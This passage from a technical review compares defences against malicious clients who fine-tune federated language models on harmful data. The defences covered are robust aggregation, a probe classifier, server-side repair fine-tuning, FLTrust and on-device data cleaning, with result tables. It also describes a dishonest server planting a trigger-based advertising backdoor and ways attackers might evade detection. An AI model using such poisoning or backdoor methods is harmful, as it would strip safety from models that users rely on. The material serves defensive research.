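Li and colleagues had all 15 clients take part in every round, and three of them, a fifth of the total, were malicious. They tested four rules on Phi-3.5-Mini, namely the median, DnC, GeoMed and ClippedClustering. GeoMed uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. ClippedClustering limits the size of updates and sorts them into groups. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, which started at 1.3%.

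| Merging rule | Medical clients | Mathematics clients | Six of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| GeoMed | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

When all the honest clients worked on the same task, ClippedClustering stopped the attack almost completely. Accuracy on that task was only slightly lower than with plain averaging, at 63.7% instead of 64.5% for medicine and 81.0% instead of 83.5% for mathematics. But ClippedClustering failed to stop the attack when half the honest clients had medical questions and half had mathematics.

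The toy example suggests why. With two tasks in the federation, the largest difference between clients is the task. If the two honest clients shared a topic, their third numbers might be 0.05 and −0.05 instead of 0.4 and −0.4. Their similarity would rise to 0.995, while the malicious client's similarity to each would be only 0.93. DnC would then remove the attacker as the odd one out.

This does not explain DnC's failure with mathematics clients alone, where the attack success rate was 36 points higher than with plain averaging. DnC may have removed honest clients and so increased the attackers' share, as in the toy example, but Li and colleagues do not report which clients it removed.

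How well these rules work also depends on the base model. Tao and colleagues tested seven rules with 30% malicious clients. With Llama 3.1 8B, LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the best MD-Judge score was 20.58, from Multi-Krum, compared with 14.81 for FedAvg. With Qwen2.5-7B and the same data, DnC raised the score from 44.23 to 67.12. FLAME, a more recent rule designed against hidden triggers, raised it from 31.35 to 69.23 when the malicious data was generated. These gains are large, but the scores without attackers were above 96. Tao and colleagues conclude that traditional statistical defences fail when clients train adapters, which is too strong given their Qwen results, and they do not explain why the two models differ.

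### A classifier trained to recognise malicious updates

Tao and colleagues took the route that the classifier in the toy example illustrates. Their system, Safe-FedLLM, trains a small classifier, or probe, on updates whose origin is already known. The probe uses only the LoRA B matrices in the first layer of the model. It takes the change in those matrices since the start of the round, joins the numbers into one long list x, scales the list to length 1 and calculates

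s = σ(a·x + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is logistic regression. The result s is the estimated probability that the update is malicious, and training sets the coefficients a and the constant c. Because of the scaling, the probe's result depends on the direction of an update, not its size. The probe can give most weight to the few numbers that distinguish harmful training, whereas cosine similarity weights every part of an update equally.

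To get labelled examples, the researchers simulated a federation in which half the clients were malicious and collected updates from the first ten rounds. The probe then stayed fixed during the real training. The three versions of the defence differ in how they turn the probe's output into a weight for each client.

- **Step-Level** applies the probe after each of a client's ten local training steps and counts a score of 0.8 or more as malicious. The client's weight is the share of benign verdicts, with older rounds counting for less.
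- **Client-Level** applies the probe once, to the finished update, and averages the resulting weights over all the rounds in which the client has taken part.
- **Shadow-Level** has each client train a second adapter that never enters the global model and serves only for detection. If the probe flags a share ρ of its steps, the client's weight is (1 − ρ)⁷. A client with one flagged step in ten keeps a weight of 0.48, and one with half its steps flagged keeps less than 0.01.

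The server averages the updates, multiplying each client's weight by its number of examples. If the average weight in a round is below 0.2, the server skips the round and keeps the previous model. This method does not need an honest majority. If one honest client has a weight near 1 and two malicious clients have weights near 0, the honest update makes up almost the whole average.

As the global model changes and the learning rate falls, updates become less like those the probe was trained on, and the probe's precision falls. Step-Level and Client-Level therefore fix every client's weight after round 20. Shadow-Level can keep evaluating clients throughout training because its second adapter does not follow the global model.

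The table compares MD-Judge scores with 30% malicious clients holding BeaverTails data.

| Method | Llama 3.1, LMSYS-Chat | Llama 3.1, WildChat | Qwen2.5, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 75.77 | 53.85 | 96.15 | 95.00 |
| FedAvg | 14.81 | 7.88 | 44.23 | 37.69 |
| DnC | 16.92 | 6.35 | 67.12 | 64.62 |
| Step-Level | 76.35 | 52.50 | 58.46 | 72.12 |
| Client-Level | 65.96 | 54.81 | 56.73 | 75.77 |
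| Shadow-Level | 77.12 | 51.35 | 96.92 | 95.96 |

Shadow-Level restored safety to about its level without an attack in all four cases. The other two versions did nearly as well with Llama 3.1, but with Qwen2.5 and LMSYS-Chat they scored lower than DnC. With Llama 3.1, Shadow-Level detected at least 99% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones, whereas Step-Level wrongly flagged up to 18% of honest ones. The three versions mostly preserved helpfulness, but Step-Level lowered MT-1 from 3.95 to 3.02 with WildChat.

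These results are compatible with the map that showed no clusters, because Ye and colleagues compared updates late in training without using labels, while Tao and colleagues trained their probe on labeled updates. Tao and colleagues also plot the updates as two separate groups, but their plotting method uses the labels to find the view that best separates the groups, so the probe's detection rates on new updates are better evidence that a difference exists.

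### What the probe requires

The server needs labelled malicious updates for the exact base model it uses. Tao and colleagues warn that a probe trained for one model may work poorly on another, and that all clients must start from the same random adapter values as the probe's training runs. The server must also see each client's update separately, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. Shadow-Level adds work for the clients. It doubled both the number of trainable weights and the listed graphics memory, though total training time rose only from 2 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes.

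The tests favoured the probe because its training updates came from the same four datasets that the simulated clients later used, although the researchers excluded the examples those clients held. They did not test the probe on malicious data from a source absent from its training. An attacker whose harmful answers differ in style or subject might produce updates that the probe does not detect.

The experiments also did not include attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. Step-Level and Client-Level use fixed weights, which would not change if a client turned malicious after round 20. Shadow-Level depends on clients to train the second adapter on the same data as the first, and the server cannot check that they do. The near-perfect detection rates therefore apply to attackers who do not try to avoid detection.

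Tao and colleagues did not compare the probe with server-side fine-tuning, even though their experiments built on Ye and colleagues' datasets and code. The scores in the two papers cannot show which method works better, because one paper used Llama 2 and the other used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The methods have different practical requirements, since server-side fine-tuning, which happens after merging, also works under secure aggregation.

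## How the server repairs the merged model, step by step

Ye and colleagues propose that the server fine-tune the merged model after the last training round, using a small dataset of safe and helpful answers. This can correct the model without the server having to identify the attackers, estimate their number or know whether there were any.

### The procedure

1. Finish federated training. The server runs all the planned rounds and keeps the adapter from the last merge. It can use FedAvg or any robust aggregation rule, because the repair begins only after merging.
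2. Assemble the defence dataset, a mix of aligned and normal data. Ye and colleagues used 1,000 examples.
3. Fine-tune the merged adapter on this dataset, for 500 steps in the main experiments. The original model weights stay frozen, and the clients take no part.
4. Evaluate the repaired model for both safety and helpfulness, on prompts that are not in the defence dataset.
5. Release the model.

Ye and colleagues ran the evaluation to measure how well their method works, and they set no minimum score for release. Anyone running such a server in practice would need to set one and plan for models that fall short, for example by training them for more steps or on different data.

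### What the repair training minimises

The repair uses the same loss as ordinary instruction tuning. Let ℓ(x, y) be that loss for one instruction x and answer y, A the set of aligned pairs, N the set of normal pairs and M the total number of pairs. The server adjusts the adapter to minimise

L = (1/M) · [ Σ ℓ(x, y) over A + Σ ℓ(x, y) over N ]

The sum over A makes harmless answers to harmful instructions more probable, and it has the most effect where the model is least safe. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of a refusal, that word adds −log 0.05 = 3.0 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1.

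The sum over N keeps the model helpful. With aligned data alone, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything, because no example would penalise a refusal. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* also warns that, because the server does not have the clients' data, training only on safety data may cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. Normal data reduces this risk for general questions, but it may do less for a specialised skill, such as answering medical exam questions, unless the server's examples cover that skill.

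The balance between the two sums depends on how many examples of each type the server includes, and Ye and colleagues do not report their split. It also depends on answer length, because ℓ is a sum over the answer's tokens. A 200-token explanation contributes ten times as many terms as a 20-token refusal, so equal numbers of each type may not have equal influence.

The server trains the merged model towards different answers rather than subtracting the malicious contribution, and the loss does not use the clients' updates. Changes the attackers' training made elsewhere in the adapter may remain.

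### How a model writes the defence data

The server can have a language model write the whole dataset. Ye and colleagues first ask the model for harmful questions that a malicious user might ask a chatbot, ten at a time, until they have enough. They then make a separate request for ordinary questions on a wide range of practical, everyday topics.

The same model then answers both sets of questions. The server leaves the ordinary questions unchanged. It adds a reminder to each harmful question that the question is dangerous and should not get a direct answer, and asks for a safe response. In the paper's example, the question is about breaking into someone's phone, and the answer begins with an explanation that this is illegal.

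The server then pairs the safe answer with the original question, leaving out the reminder. People who ask harmful questions will not add a reminder themselves, so the model has to learn to give the safe answer without one. If the training pair included the reminder, the model would mainly practise giving safe answers when reminded, which it can already do.

The loss formula shows why this works. Call the reminder r. The answers in the dataset follow the distribution p(y | x, r), but the model trains on x alone. The average loss over many such answers is lowest when

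p_repaired(y | x) = p_generator(y | x, r)

Ideally, the model would behave without the reminder as the generator behaved with it. In practice, 500 steps on 1,000 examples will only move the model in that direction, and the change must also carry over to harmful questions outside the dataset.

The malicious clients' generated data comes from almost the same process, with an addition that steers the answers toward harmful ones. Ye and colleagues state that the aligned and unaligned data share the same generated harmful questions. In the runs with generated attack data, the server may therefore have repaired the model on the same questions the attackers used, which a real server could not count on. The repair also improved safety in the runs where attackers used BeaverTails, in which the server did not have this advantage.

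### Three sources of data

Ye and colleagues distinguish three versions of the repair by how much outside help the server needs.

At Level 1, the server samples aligned and normal examples from an existing dataset. It doesn't have to generate any data, but the dataset's creators have already decided which harms the data covers and how the answers sound. Tao and colleagues note that collecting good instruction and safety data in one place is expensive and often restricted by privacy rules and policy, so a server may have to use public data. Ye and colleagues do not name the dataset behind their Level 1 results, so it is hard to tell whether a weak result is due to the approach or the choice of data.

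At Level 2, an outside model writes both the questions and the answers. Ye and colleagues used a Mistral model that had no contact with the clients, so the attack could not affect its answers. The attackers also generated their data with a Mistral model, which shows how strongly an added line can steer such a model toward safe or harmful answers. The server has to rely on the outside model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, and the repaired model may learn its errors as well as its refusals. A well-aligned outside model might also refuse to write harmful questions.

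Level 3, which Ye and colleagues call self-alignment, uses the merged model to generate the alignment data, so the server needs no outside model or data. But the server has to wait until federated training is over to do this, whereas it can prepare the data for Levels 1 and 2 in advance.

### Why a damaged model can still write safe answers

At Level 3, the server prompts the model for examples of how to refuse harmful requests, even though the model has learned to comply with them. This can work if the attack changed the model's usual response to harmful questions without removing its ability to give a safe one.

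One reason to expect this is that the malicious clients trained on harmful questions followed by harmful answers, with no reminder in between, so nothing in their data taught the model to ignore one. Another is that the base model had already been trained on a great deal of text about what is illegal or dangerous. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises research which found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a sparse set of a model's parameters. If so, an attack may do much of its damage by making "Certainly" a more probable opening than "Sorry", and a reminder placed just before the answer could reverse that.

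Some indirect evidence also suggests that a model's own output can make it safer. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) cites work on self-distillation, in which a model generates its own training data, and reports that fine-tuning on this data reduced harmful tendencies. That work did not involve a model that attackers had deliberately damaged. The better evidence is that Level 3 raised the MD-Judge score in all four main settings. This would be hard to explain if most of the generated answers had been harmful, but Ye and colleagues do not report what share was safe.

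That share largely determines how safe Level 3 can make the model. Suppose the damaged model answers harmful questions safely 10% of the time without the reminder and 80% of the time with it. Out of 500 answers generated with the reminder, about 400 would be safe and 100 harmful. The server would train on those 100 as if they were aligned, so by the formula above it would be aiming for 80% safety, not 100%. If the attack also lowered the share with the reminder to 10%, the repair would achieve nothing.

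An attacker who expected a Level 3 repair could try to cause this by training the model to ignore safety reminders. Ye and colleagues did not test this attack. Level 2 would not have this weakness, because its answers come from a model the attacker cannot reach.

The server could filter out harmful answers before training, a step that Ye and colleagues do not describe. A filter needs testing on the kind of data it will process. In *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, Noh and Baek (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, on a dataset of sensitive questions. As released, it caught 0.5% of the harmful answers. After further training on similar data, it caught 73.7%, but only 56.7% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Much of that dataset concerns biased or controversial statements, so Llama Guard might do better on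 plainly dangerous instructions. MD-Judge could also serve as a filter, but then its score would no longer be an independent test of the repaired model.

### How large the repair is

The repair is small next to the federated training it follows. In the main experiments of Ye and colleagues, three clients trained for ten steps in each of 100 rounds, with 16 examples per step. That makes

100 × 3 × 10 × 16 = 48,000 sample passes

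where one sample pass means that one example goes through training once. With three malicious clients out of ten, an average of 30% of these passes, or 14,400, used harmful data. Because the server draws clients at random, the actual number would typically vary by about 1,100 from run to run.

Ye and colleagues do not give a separate batch size for the repair. If it was also 16, the repair took 500 × 16 = 8,000 sample passes. With a batch size of 4, it would have taken 2,000.

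| | Federated training | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Different examples | 5,000, of which 1,500 malicious | 1,000 |
| Sample passes | 48,000, of which about 14,400 malicious | 8,000 |
| Average passes per example | 9.6 | 8 |
| Consecutive steps | 1,000 | 500 |

By this count, the server's repair uses about one-sixth as many passes as the clients used, and a little over half as many as the attackers used. But each repair pass affects the global model more than a client's pass does, because the server does not average the result with other updates.

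Counting consecutive steps gives a fairer comparison of the attack and the repair. Clients train in parallel within each round, so 100 rounds of ten steps amount to 1,000 consecutive steps. If malicious clients have 30% of the weight on average, their influence is roughly that of 300 steps of purely malicious training. The repair has 500 steps, or 250 that push towards refusal if half the training is on aligned data, so it is about as large as the attack. This rough estimate ignores the learning rate, which started at 0.00005 for the clients and fell over the rounds. Ye and colleagues do not say what rate the repair used.

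They varied the number of repair steps at Level 3 from 100 to 500. Safety improved at every step count, even at 100, when the model would have seen each example fewer than twice. Helpfulness, as measured by MT-1, was highest in all four settings at 400 steps, not at the 500 used in the main experiments.

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* argues that existing methods for preserving safety need either large amounts of synthetic safety data or a lot of extra computation. Neither seems a serious obstacle here, because a model can write 1,000 short examples quickly, and Ye and colleagues ran all their training on one consumer graphics card.

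Li and colleagues describe the repair as a central step after federated training, but in their simulation three extra clients with safety data carried it out. These clients joined the experiment in which the attackers left after about five of the 14 rounds, and only they trained in the last four rounds. At the paper's default settings of 50 steps per round and 4 examples per step, each took 200 steps, and together they processed 2,400 examples, counting repeats. The learning rate was 0.001. Their data came from CAI-Conversation-Harmless, a public set of AI-written conversations intended for safety training, which makes this a Level 1 repair. Attack success fell below 10%, about where it had been before the attack, but accuracy on the clients' task also fell.

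### Waiting until the last round

A repair after the last round protects people who use the released model, but not anyone who uses the model before then. In some federations, clients may use the global model they receive each round, for example to power a feature on their phones, and that model may be unsafe until training ends. The server also cannot stop a malicious client from keeping an unrepaired copy.

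The server could repair the model earlier, but the clients' next updates might undo the repair. In the ten-client simulation, one more round would include an average of 144 sample passes on harmful data. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning all of a model's weights on 100 malicious examples was enough to corrupt its alignment, though that experiment had no honest clients to dilute the effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes an "elasticity" effect, in which a fine-tuned model quickly slips back towards the behaviour it learned in pre-training. Li and colleagues attacked chat models that had received far more safety training than a 500-step repair provides, and those models lost much of their safety within about five rounds.

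Neither Li and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues let malicious clients train the model again after the repair, so their results do not show how long the repair lasts. A server that continues training after the repair is in the same position as the commercial fine-tuning services described in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which align a model and then train it on customer data that may be harmful. The paper treats the loss of safety as a kind of forgetting and looks for training methods that preserve the earlier alignment. In a federation, these methods would have to run on the clients' machines, and a malicious client could choose not to use them.

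Some federations have no last round because training keeps moving from one task to the next. For this setting, Ma and colleagues use a detector that predicts how risky each client is from how far its adapter has moved from a fixed reference point for the current task. The detector needs new labelled examples of benign and malicious updates as the tasks change. A server that repairs the model instead would have to do so before every release.

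### Repairing in every round

Noh and Baek tested a server that repairs the merged model each round before sending it back to the clients. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 50 rounds with 20 clients, five of which took part in each round. Each client held 1,000 answers to sensitive questions, about 30% of them harmful, and there were no separate attackers.

They repaired the model with constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises a harmful answer against written principles and then rewrites it. The server trains the global model to give the rewritten answer to the original question. As with the reminder, the training pair leaves out the request that produced the safer text. Direct preference optimisation then makes the rewritten answer more probable than the harmful one. The loss used by Ye and colleagues doesn't include this comparison because it covers only good answers.

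The table gives the results with FedAvg. The AdvBench column is a Rule score. The HHH column is the percentage of cases in which the model picks the safer of two answers. The MT-Bench column covers the whole test, not only the first turn.

| Model | AdvBench | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before federated training | 99.6 | 60.0 | 6.8 |
| Federated training only | 72.5 | 49.3 | 2.7 |
| With filtering by clients | 81.2 | 51.8 | 2.4 |
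| With repair in every round | 96.2 | 57.3 | 5.8 |
| With both | 96.3 | 63.7 | 6.1 |

The repair recovered most of the lost safety and most of the lost helpfulness. The gain in helpfulness may be specific to this experiment, because the clients' data contained no ordinary instructions and training on it had damaged the model's general abilities far more than in the simulations of Ye and colleagues. Clients run the filter, the same fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, on their own data before training. This can help honest clients who hold harmful text by accident, but a malicious client would skip the filter.

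The repair was also much larger relative to the harm. In each round, the server trained for 50 steps and the clients for 25. Because 30% of the clients' data was harmful, their harmful training was equivalent to about 7.5 steps on purely harmful data, and the server took nearly seven times as many repair steps. The same calculation for Ye and colleagues gives 500 repair steps against 300 harmful ones. The good result may therefore be due as much to the amount of repair as to its timing.

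Noh and Baek did not compare their method with a single 2,500-step repair after the last round. That comparison would distinguish between the two explanations. Because they repaired the model at the end of every round, the final scores also come from a freshly repaired model. These scores do not measure how much safety the model lost each time the clients trained it, and that loss determines how safe the model is on a client's machine between repairs.

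Frequent repair takes up server time. On four data-centre graphics cards, 50 steps took 3.2 minutes, which adds up to 160 minutes over 50 rounds. The federated training took 140 minutes, so the repair more than doubled the total. A complete pass through the safety data would have taken 80 minutes per round, or about 67 hours in all. A server could reduce the repair time by repairing the model every few rounds or by taking fewer steps. For instance, the 500 steps that Ye and colleagues used would come to five per round if spread over 100 rounds, but neither paper tested such a light schedule.

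## Why the server uses its own data

Ye and colleagues have the server supply the safety data for the repair, rather than the clients or anyone else, because of what the server can observe and whom it can trust. Their reasoning is fairly sound when the threat is malicious clients, but it requires an honest server, and the server may lack the data needed to preserve what the model learned from the clients.

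### The case for server data

A promise, more than a technical limit, keeps the server from inspecting the clients' data, because updates can reveal what a client trained on. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, reconstructed training text from the updates of simulated clients with medical, legal and mental-health questions. A server could search such text for harmful answers, but that would break its promise not to read the clients' private data.

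The server also cannot check a client's claim that its data is safe. If it asked for a sample, a malicious client could send clean examples and train on harmful ones. The threat model in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* gives an attacker full control of its local training, including the data, the loss function and the learning rate. The update is then the only evidence of what the client did. The probe built by Tao and colleagues detects malicious clients well from their updates, but they tested it only on attackers who do not try to avoid detection.

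That leaves the server, which most of these threat models assume to be honest. For the repair, the server must train the model as promised, but clients do not have to trust it with their data, because the repair does not use any of it. Even a server that tries to reconstruct private data from updates, like the one in *SafeLM*, could carry out the repair correctly.

The repair starts from the merged adapter, so the server does not have to judge which clients are malicious, and the method should also work under secure aggregation, although Ye and colleagues do not report testing the two together. However, the server never learns who the attackers are, so they stay in the federation and can attack the next model.

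### FLTrust

Giving the server trusted data was proposed before the safety attack. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) argued in *FLTrust* that rules such as Krum and the median fail because any client could be malicious, so the server has no reliable update to compare the others with. Their server collects a small clean dataset for the clients' task, called the root dataset. About 100 examples can be enough. Google made such a dataset for its next-word predictor by having employees type on its phone keyboard.

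In each round, the server trains a copy of the global model on the root dataset, just as a client would, and obtains its own update g₀. Client i's update gᵢ then gets a trust score based on its cosine similarity to g₀:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

An update that points in the same direction as the server's scores 1. One that points at a right angle to it, or away from it, scores 0 and drops out. The server rescales each update to the length of its own, so that no client gains influence by sending large numbers, and averages the results:

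g = Σ TSᵢ · (|g₀| / |gᵢ|) · gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

If two clients score 0.8 and 0.2, their shares of the average are 80% and 20%. A client can't increase its share by overstating how many examples it has, because the shares don't depend on that number.

The server's own update affects the scores and the lengths but is not part of the average. Cao and colleagues left it out because the root dataset is small and may differ from the clients' data, so including the update with a trust score of 1 could make the global model worse.

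FLTrust does not need an honest majority. On a handwritten-digit dataset, its error rate was 4% under every attack Cao and colleagues tried, including one designed against FLTrust in which 60% of the clients colluded. FedAvg had the same error rate without any attack. Their proof covers any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that the root data and the client data come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the loss function has a single lowest point, which is not true of language models. The experiments used five image datasets and one dataset of smartphone motion data.

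### Judging clients or retraining the model

FLTrust uses the server's data to judge clients, while server-side fine-tuning uses it to retrain the model. FLTrust judges clients in every round, so it can also protect people who use the model before training ends, but it does not work under ordinary secure aggregation.

FLTrust needs only clean data, but the probe of Tao and colleagues and the risk detector of Ma and colleagues, which also evaluate clients, need labelled malicious updates. Ma and colleagues could label theirs because they knew which clients in their simulation were malicious, which a real server would not know.

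For the safety attack, the trust scores depend heavily on what that clean data contains. In the toy example from the comparison of updates, the honest clients send (1, 0, 0.4) and (1, 0, −0.4), and the malicious client sends (1, 0.4, 0). The first number represents detailed answers and the second represents compliance with harmful requests. The table shows the trust scores for four possible root datasets, again using illustrative numbers.

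| Root dataset | Server's update | Honest score | Malicious score | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | (1, 0, 0) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 33% |
| Some refusals | (1, −0.4, 0) | 0.86 | 0.72 | 30% |
| Mostly refusals | (0.4, −1, 0) | 0.34 | 0 | 0% |
| Refusals only | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | none |

If the root dataset contains only ordinary instructions, FLTrust cannot distinguish the attacker from the honest clients. Adding some refusals barely reduces the attacker's share, but when the dataset is mostly refusals, FLTrust excludes the attacker completely. With only refusals, every client scores zero, and one version of the algorithm then applies the server's own update, which amounts to training the model on server data, as in the repair. In this example, FLTrust can stop the attack only with a suitable mix, which the server would have to find without knowing which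 clients are malicious.

Neither Ye and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues tested FLTrust against harmful fine-tuning, although Tao and colleagues cite it. The closest test is in *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), where ten clients fine-tuned a model that recognises sketches. The malicious clients trained it to label any sketch with a small white pattern in one corner as a doughnut. FLTrust reduced the attack's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8% with three malicious clients, and from 31.3% to 4.0% with five. Accuracy on ordinary sketches hardly changed. When all ten clients were malicious, the attack succeeded 50.2% of the time under FLTrust and 54.7% under FedAvg.

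No client in these experiments received a trust score of zero. With three attackers, the average score was 0.42 for honest clients and 0.22 for malicious ones, which cut the attackers' share of the average from 34% to 18%. Perifanis and Pavlidis suggest that the rescaling also helped, because the attack weakened by more than this reduction would explain. With five attackers, the attack's success rate was still rising slowly when training stopped after 50 rounds.

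The conditions favoured FLTrust. The root dataset held 1,000 sketches from the same ten categories as the clients' data, and the clients trained only the model's last layer, which has 12,810 weights. A server that fine-tunes a language model on private medical text would have more trouble finding root data that matches the clients' data so well.

### Safety training by the clients

Another option is to ask clients to include safety data in their own training. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, ten clients fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 500 instructions each. The MD-Judge score was 95 when 3% of each client's data was safety data and 38.5 when none was. The MT-1 scores were almost the same, at 4.23 and 4.24. All the clients in this comparison were honest.

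Three per cent of 500 is only 15 examples per client, but each client trained on them 300 times, with ten passes through the data in each of 30 rounds. That makes 45,000 sample passes on safety data across the federation, compared with about 8,000 passes on all data in the repair by Ye and colleagues, if its batch size was 16. The result therefore shows that safety training can work with few distinct examples, but not that a small amount of training is enough.

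*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, the survey by Li and colleagues, warns that mixing safety examples into the training data usually works only with a large number of examples. It also describes a method for commercial fine-tuning services that needs only 11. The provider adds these to the customer's data, each with a secret prefix that the model learns to associate with safe answers. The provider can do this because it holds the customer's data, whereas a federated server would have to send the examples to the clients and trust the clients to use them.

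Malicious clients could leave out the safety data. Honest clients that included it would still push the model back towards refusing harmful requests, but it is unclear whether safety data making up 3% of each honest client's data would be enough to counter attackers whose data is entirely harmful. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* does not settle this, because its attackers tried to add refusals rather than remove them.

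### Cleaning data on the clients' devices

*FedDetox* (April 2026) describes a way for clients to clean their own data. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, is too large for a phone, so the server trains a classifier with 25 million parameters to imitate it. When Llama Guard misses an unsafe example, the server uses the correct label instead. It then sends the classifier to the clients.

Each client runs the classifier on its prompts before training. If the estimated probability that a prompt is unsafe exceeds a threshold, the client pairs the prompt with a stock refusal. It then uses direct preference optimisation, with the refusal as preferred and the original harmful answer as dispreferred.

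The researchers simulated ten clients fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. About 40% of the training prompts were harmful. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Before federated training | 10.8% |
| Federated training without cleaning | 30.8% |
| Clients discard flagged examples | 25.6% |
| Clients replace harmful answers with refusals | 14.0% |

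Discarding the flagged data helped only slightly, and most of the gain came from the refusals. This supports training on aligned data rather than just excluding harmful data, although some harmful examples probably got past the classifier. The cleaned model still complied with 94.4% of the harmless prompts in a test for excessive refusal, slightly more than the original model. On a truthfulness test it scored 38.9%, less than halfway from the 33.9% without cleaning to the 45.8% when all the training data was benign.

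*FedDetox* assumes that clients are willing to remove harmful material they hold unknowingly. Like the client-side filter Noh and Baek tested, it addresses only accidental harm, because a malicious client can skip the classifier or ignore its result. The server's repair also addresses deliberate harm, and a federation could use both methods.

### Skills for which the server has no data

The main technical objection to server-side training is that it may erase what the clients taught the model, because the server has none of their task data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* leaves safety training to the clients for this reason.

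Zhu and colleagues give some evidence of how serious this could be, although they studied an attack by the server. Four simulated clients trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, and the server then fine-tuned the merged model on 200 examples. A language model graded the answers to ordinary medical questions out of ten.

| Data for the server's fine-tuning | Answer quality |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.69 |
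| Medical questions and answers written by a language model | 4.67 |
| A public medical dataset unlike the clients' data | 5.75 |
| Data like the clients' own | 7.47 |

One-tenth of the examples in each of the three sets were used for the attack, so that share is unlikely to explain the large differences between them. Even medical data lowered the quality of medical answers when it differed from the clients' data. Part of the drop may reflect a change in answering style rather than lost knowledge, but a federation of hospitals would want to avoid either.

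The normal data in the defence dataset only partly addresses this objection, and Ye and colleagues claim only that it "mitigates" the loss of helpfulness. Their normal questions cover everyday topics, which do little to preserve a specialised skill. To protect that skill, the server would need examples that resemble the clients' data, but clients often form a federation because such data is not available in one place.

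The server could use the merged model to generate questions and answers in the clients' field, since the model has already learned from their data. Ye and colleagues did not try this. The model's mistakes would enter the defence dataset, and the model might repeat private text from the clients' data.

### One safety policy for every client

Whoever chooses the defence data also decides which requests the model refuses. A question about lethal drug doses may call for a refusal in a public phone app but a precise answer in a hospital. Each client has some influence on such cases through its own data during federated training, but none during the repair. If the server uses an existing dataset or an outside model, it may adopt the judgments of people who know nothing about the federation.

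The server could reduce this problem by publishing the defence dataset before the repair, so that clients can object to particular examples. This should be safe when the examples come from a public dataset or an outside model, because neither contains the clients' private data. If the merged model wrote the examples, the server would first have to check them for text that the model had memorised.

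### If the server is dishonest

The scheme fails if the server is dishonest, because the server can train the model on any data. Zhu and colleagues studied a server that inserts advertising into a question-answering model, so that the model recommends a particular clinic when a user's question contains a certain phrase. The server adds this behaviour just before releasing the model, because later updates from honest clients would probably weaken it. Ye and colleagues also apply their repair just before release.

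The attack worked almost every time and had little effect on other answers. The server reconstructed text from 5–20% of the clients' updates to make its training data resemble theirs. Secure aggregation should make this harder. In the sketch experiments of Perifanis and Pavlidis, a server that saw only the merged update of five clients did worse than an uninformed guess at estimating how often each label occurred. But hiding the updates would not prevent the attack. When the server instead used data written by a language model, it still got its advertisement into 93% of the targeted answers, although the answers became much worse.

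Any server that releases the final model could tamper with it, but the repair makes tampering harder to notice because clients expect the released model to differ from the merged one. The server could let clients check its work by publishing the merged adapter, the defence dataset and the training settings. A client could then repeat the 500 training steps on one graphics card and compare the result with the released model, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. This check would reveal tampering after the merge, but clients could not detect a false merged adapter without seeing one another's updates.

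## How well the repair works in its authors' experiments

In every attack that Ye and colleagues simulated, the server's repair made the merged model safer. When an outside model wrote the defence data, the repaired model scored higher on MD-Judge than a federated model trained without attackers. The size of the benefit depends on the source of the defence data and on the safety measure. The comparison with unattacked models also makes the repair look better than it is, because those models were not very safe.

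### The four main settings

In the main experiments, seven honest clients held LMSYS-Chat or WildChat data, and three malicious clients held BeaverTails or generated data. Each table cell lists the Rule, MD-Judge and MT-1 scores in that order. The server takes its data from an existing dataset at Level 1, from a Mistral model's output at Level 2, and from the merged model's own output at Level 3.

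| Model | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.88 / 66.15 / 4.19 | 79.04 / 43.27 / 4.75 | 82.88 / 66.15 / 4.19 | 79.04 / 43.27 / 4.75 |
| Attack, no repair | 49.81 / 25.96 / 4.14 | 38.65 / 12.31 / 4.54 | 43.27 / 11.35 / 4.19 | 30.58 / 5.78 / 4.40 |
| Level 1 | 68.65 / 44.23 / 4.11 | 57.31 / 17.50 / 4.85 | 71.15 / 34.32 / 4.19 | 50.38 / 13.27 / 4.61 |
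| Level 2 | 77.31 / 84.23 / 4.23 | 82.12 / 82.12 / 4.33 | 78.08 / 83.08 / 4.18 | 77.12 / 72.50 / 4.13 |
| Level 3 | 62.69 / 72.88 / 3.73 | 51.54 / 57.69 / 4.39 | 75.96 / 72.69 / 3.89 | 58.08 / 62.12 / 4.33 |

Level 2 had the best safety scores in all four settings. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as at most 69%, which matches the result for WildChat and BeaverTails, where the MD-Judge score rose by 69.81 points, from 12.31 to 82.12. The tables contain larger gains of 71.73 points with LMSYS-Chat and generated data, and 80.38 points in a separate experiment with programming data.

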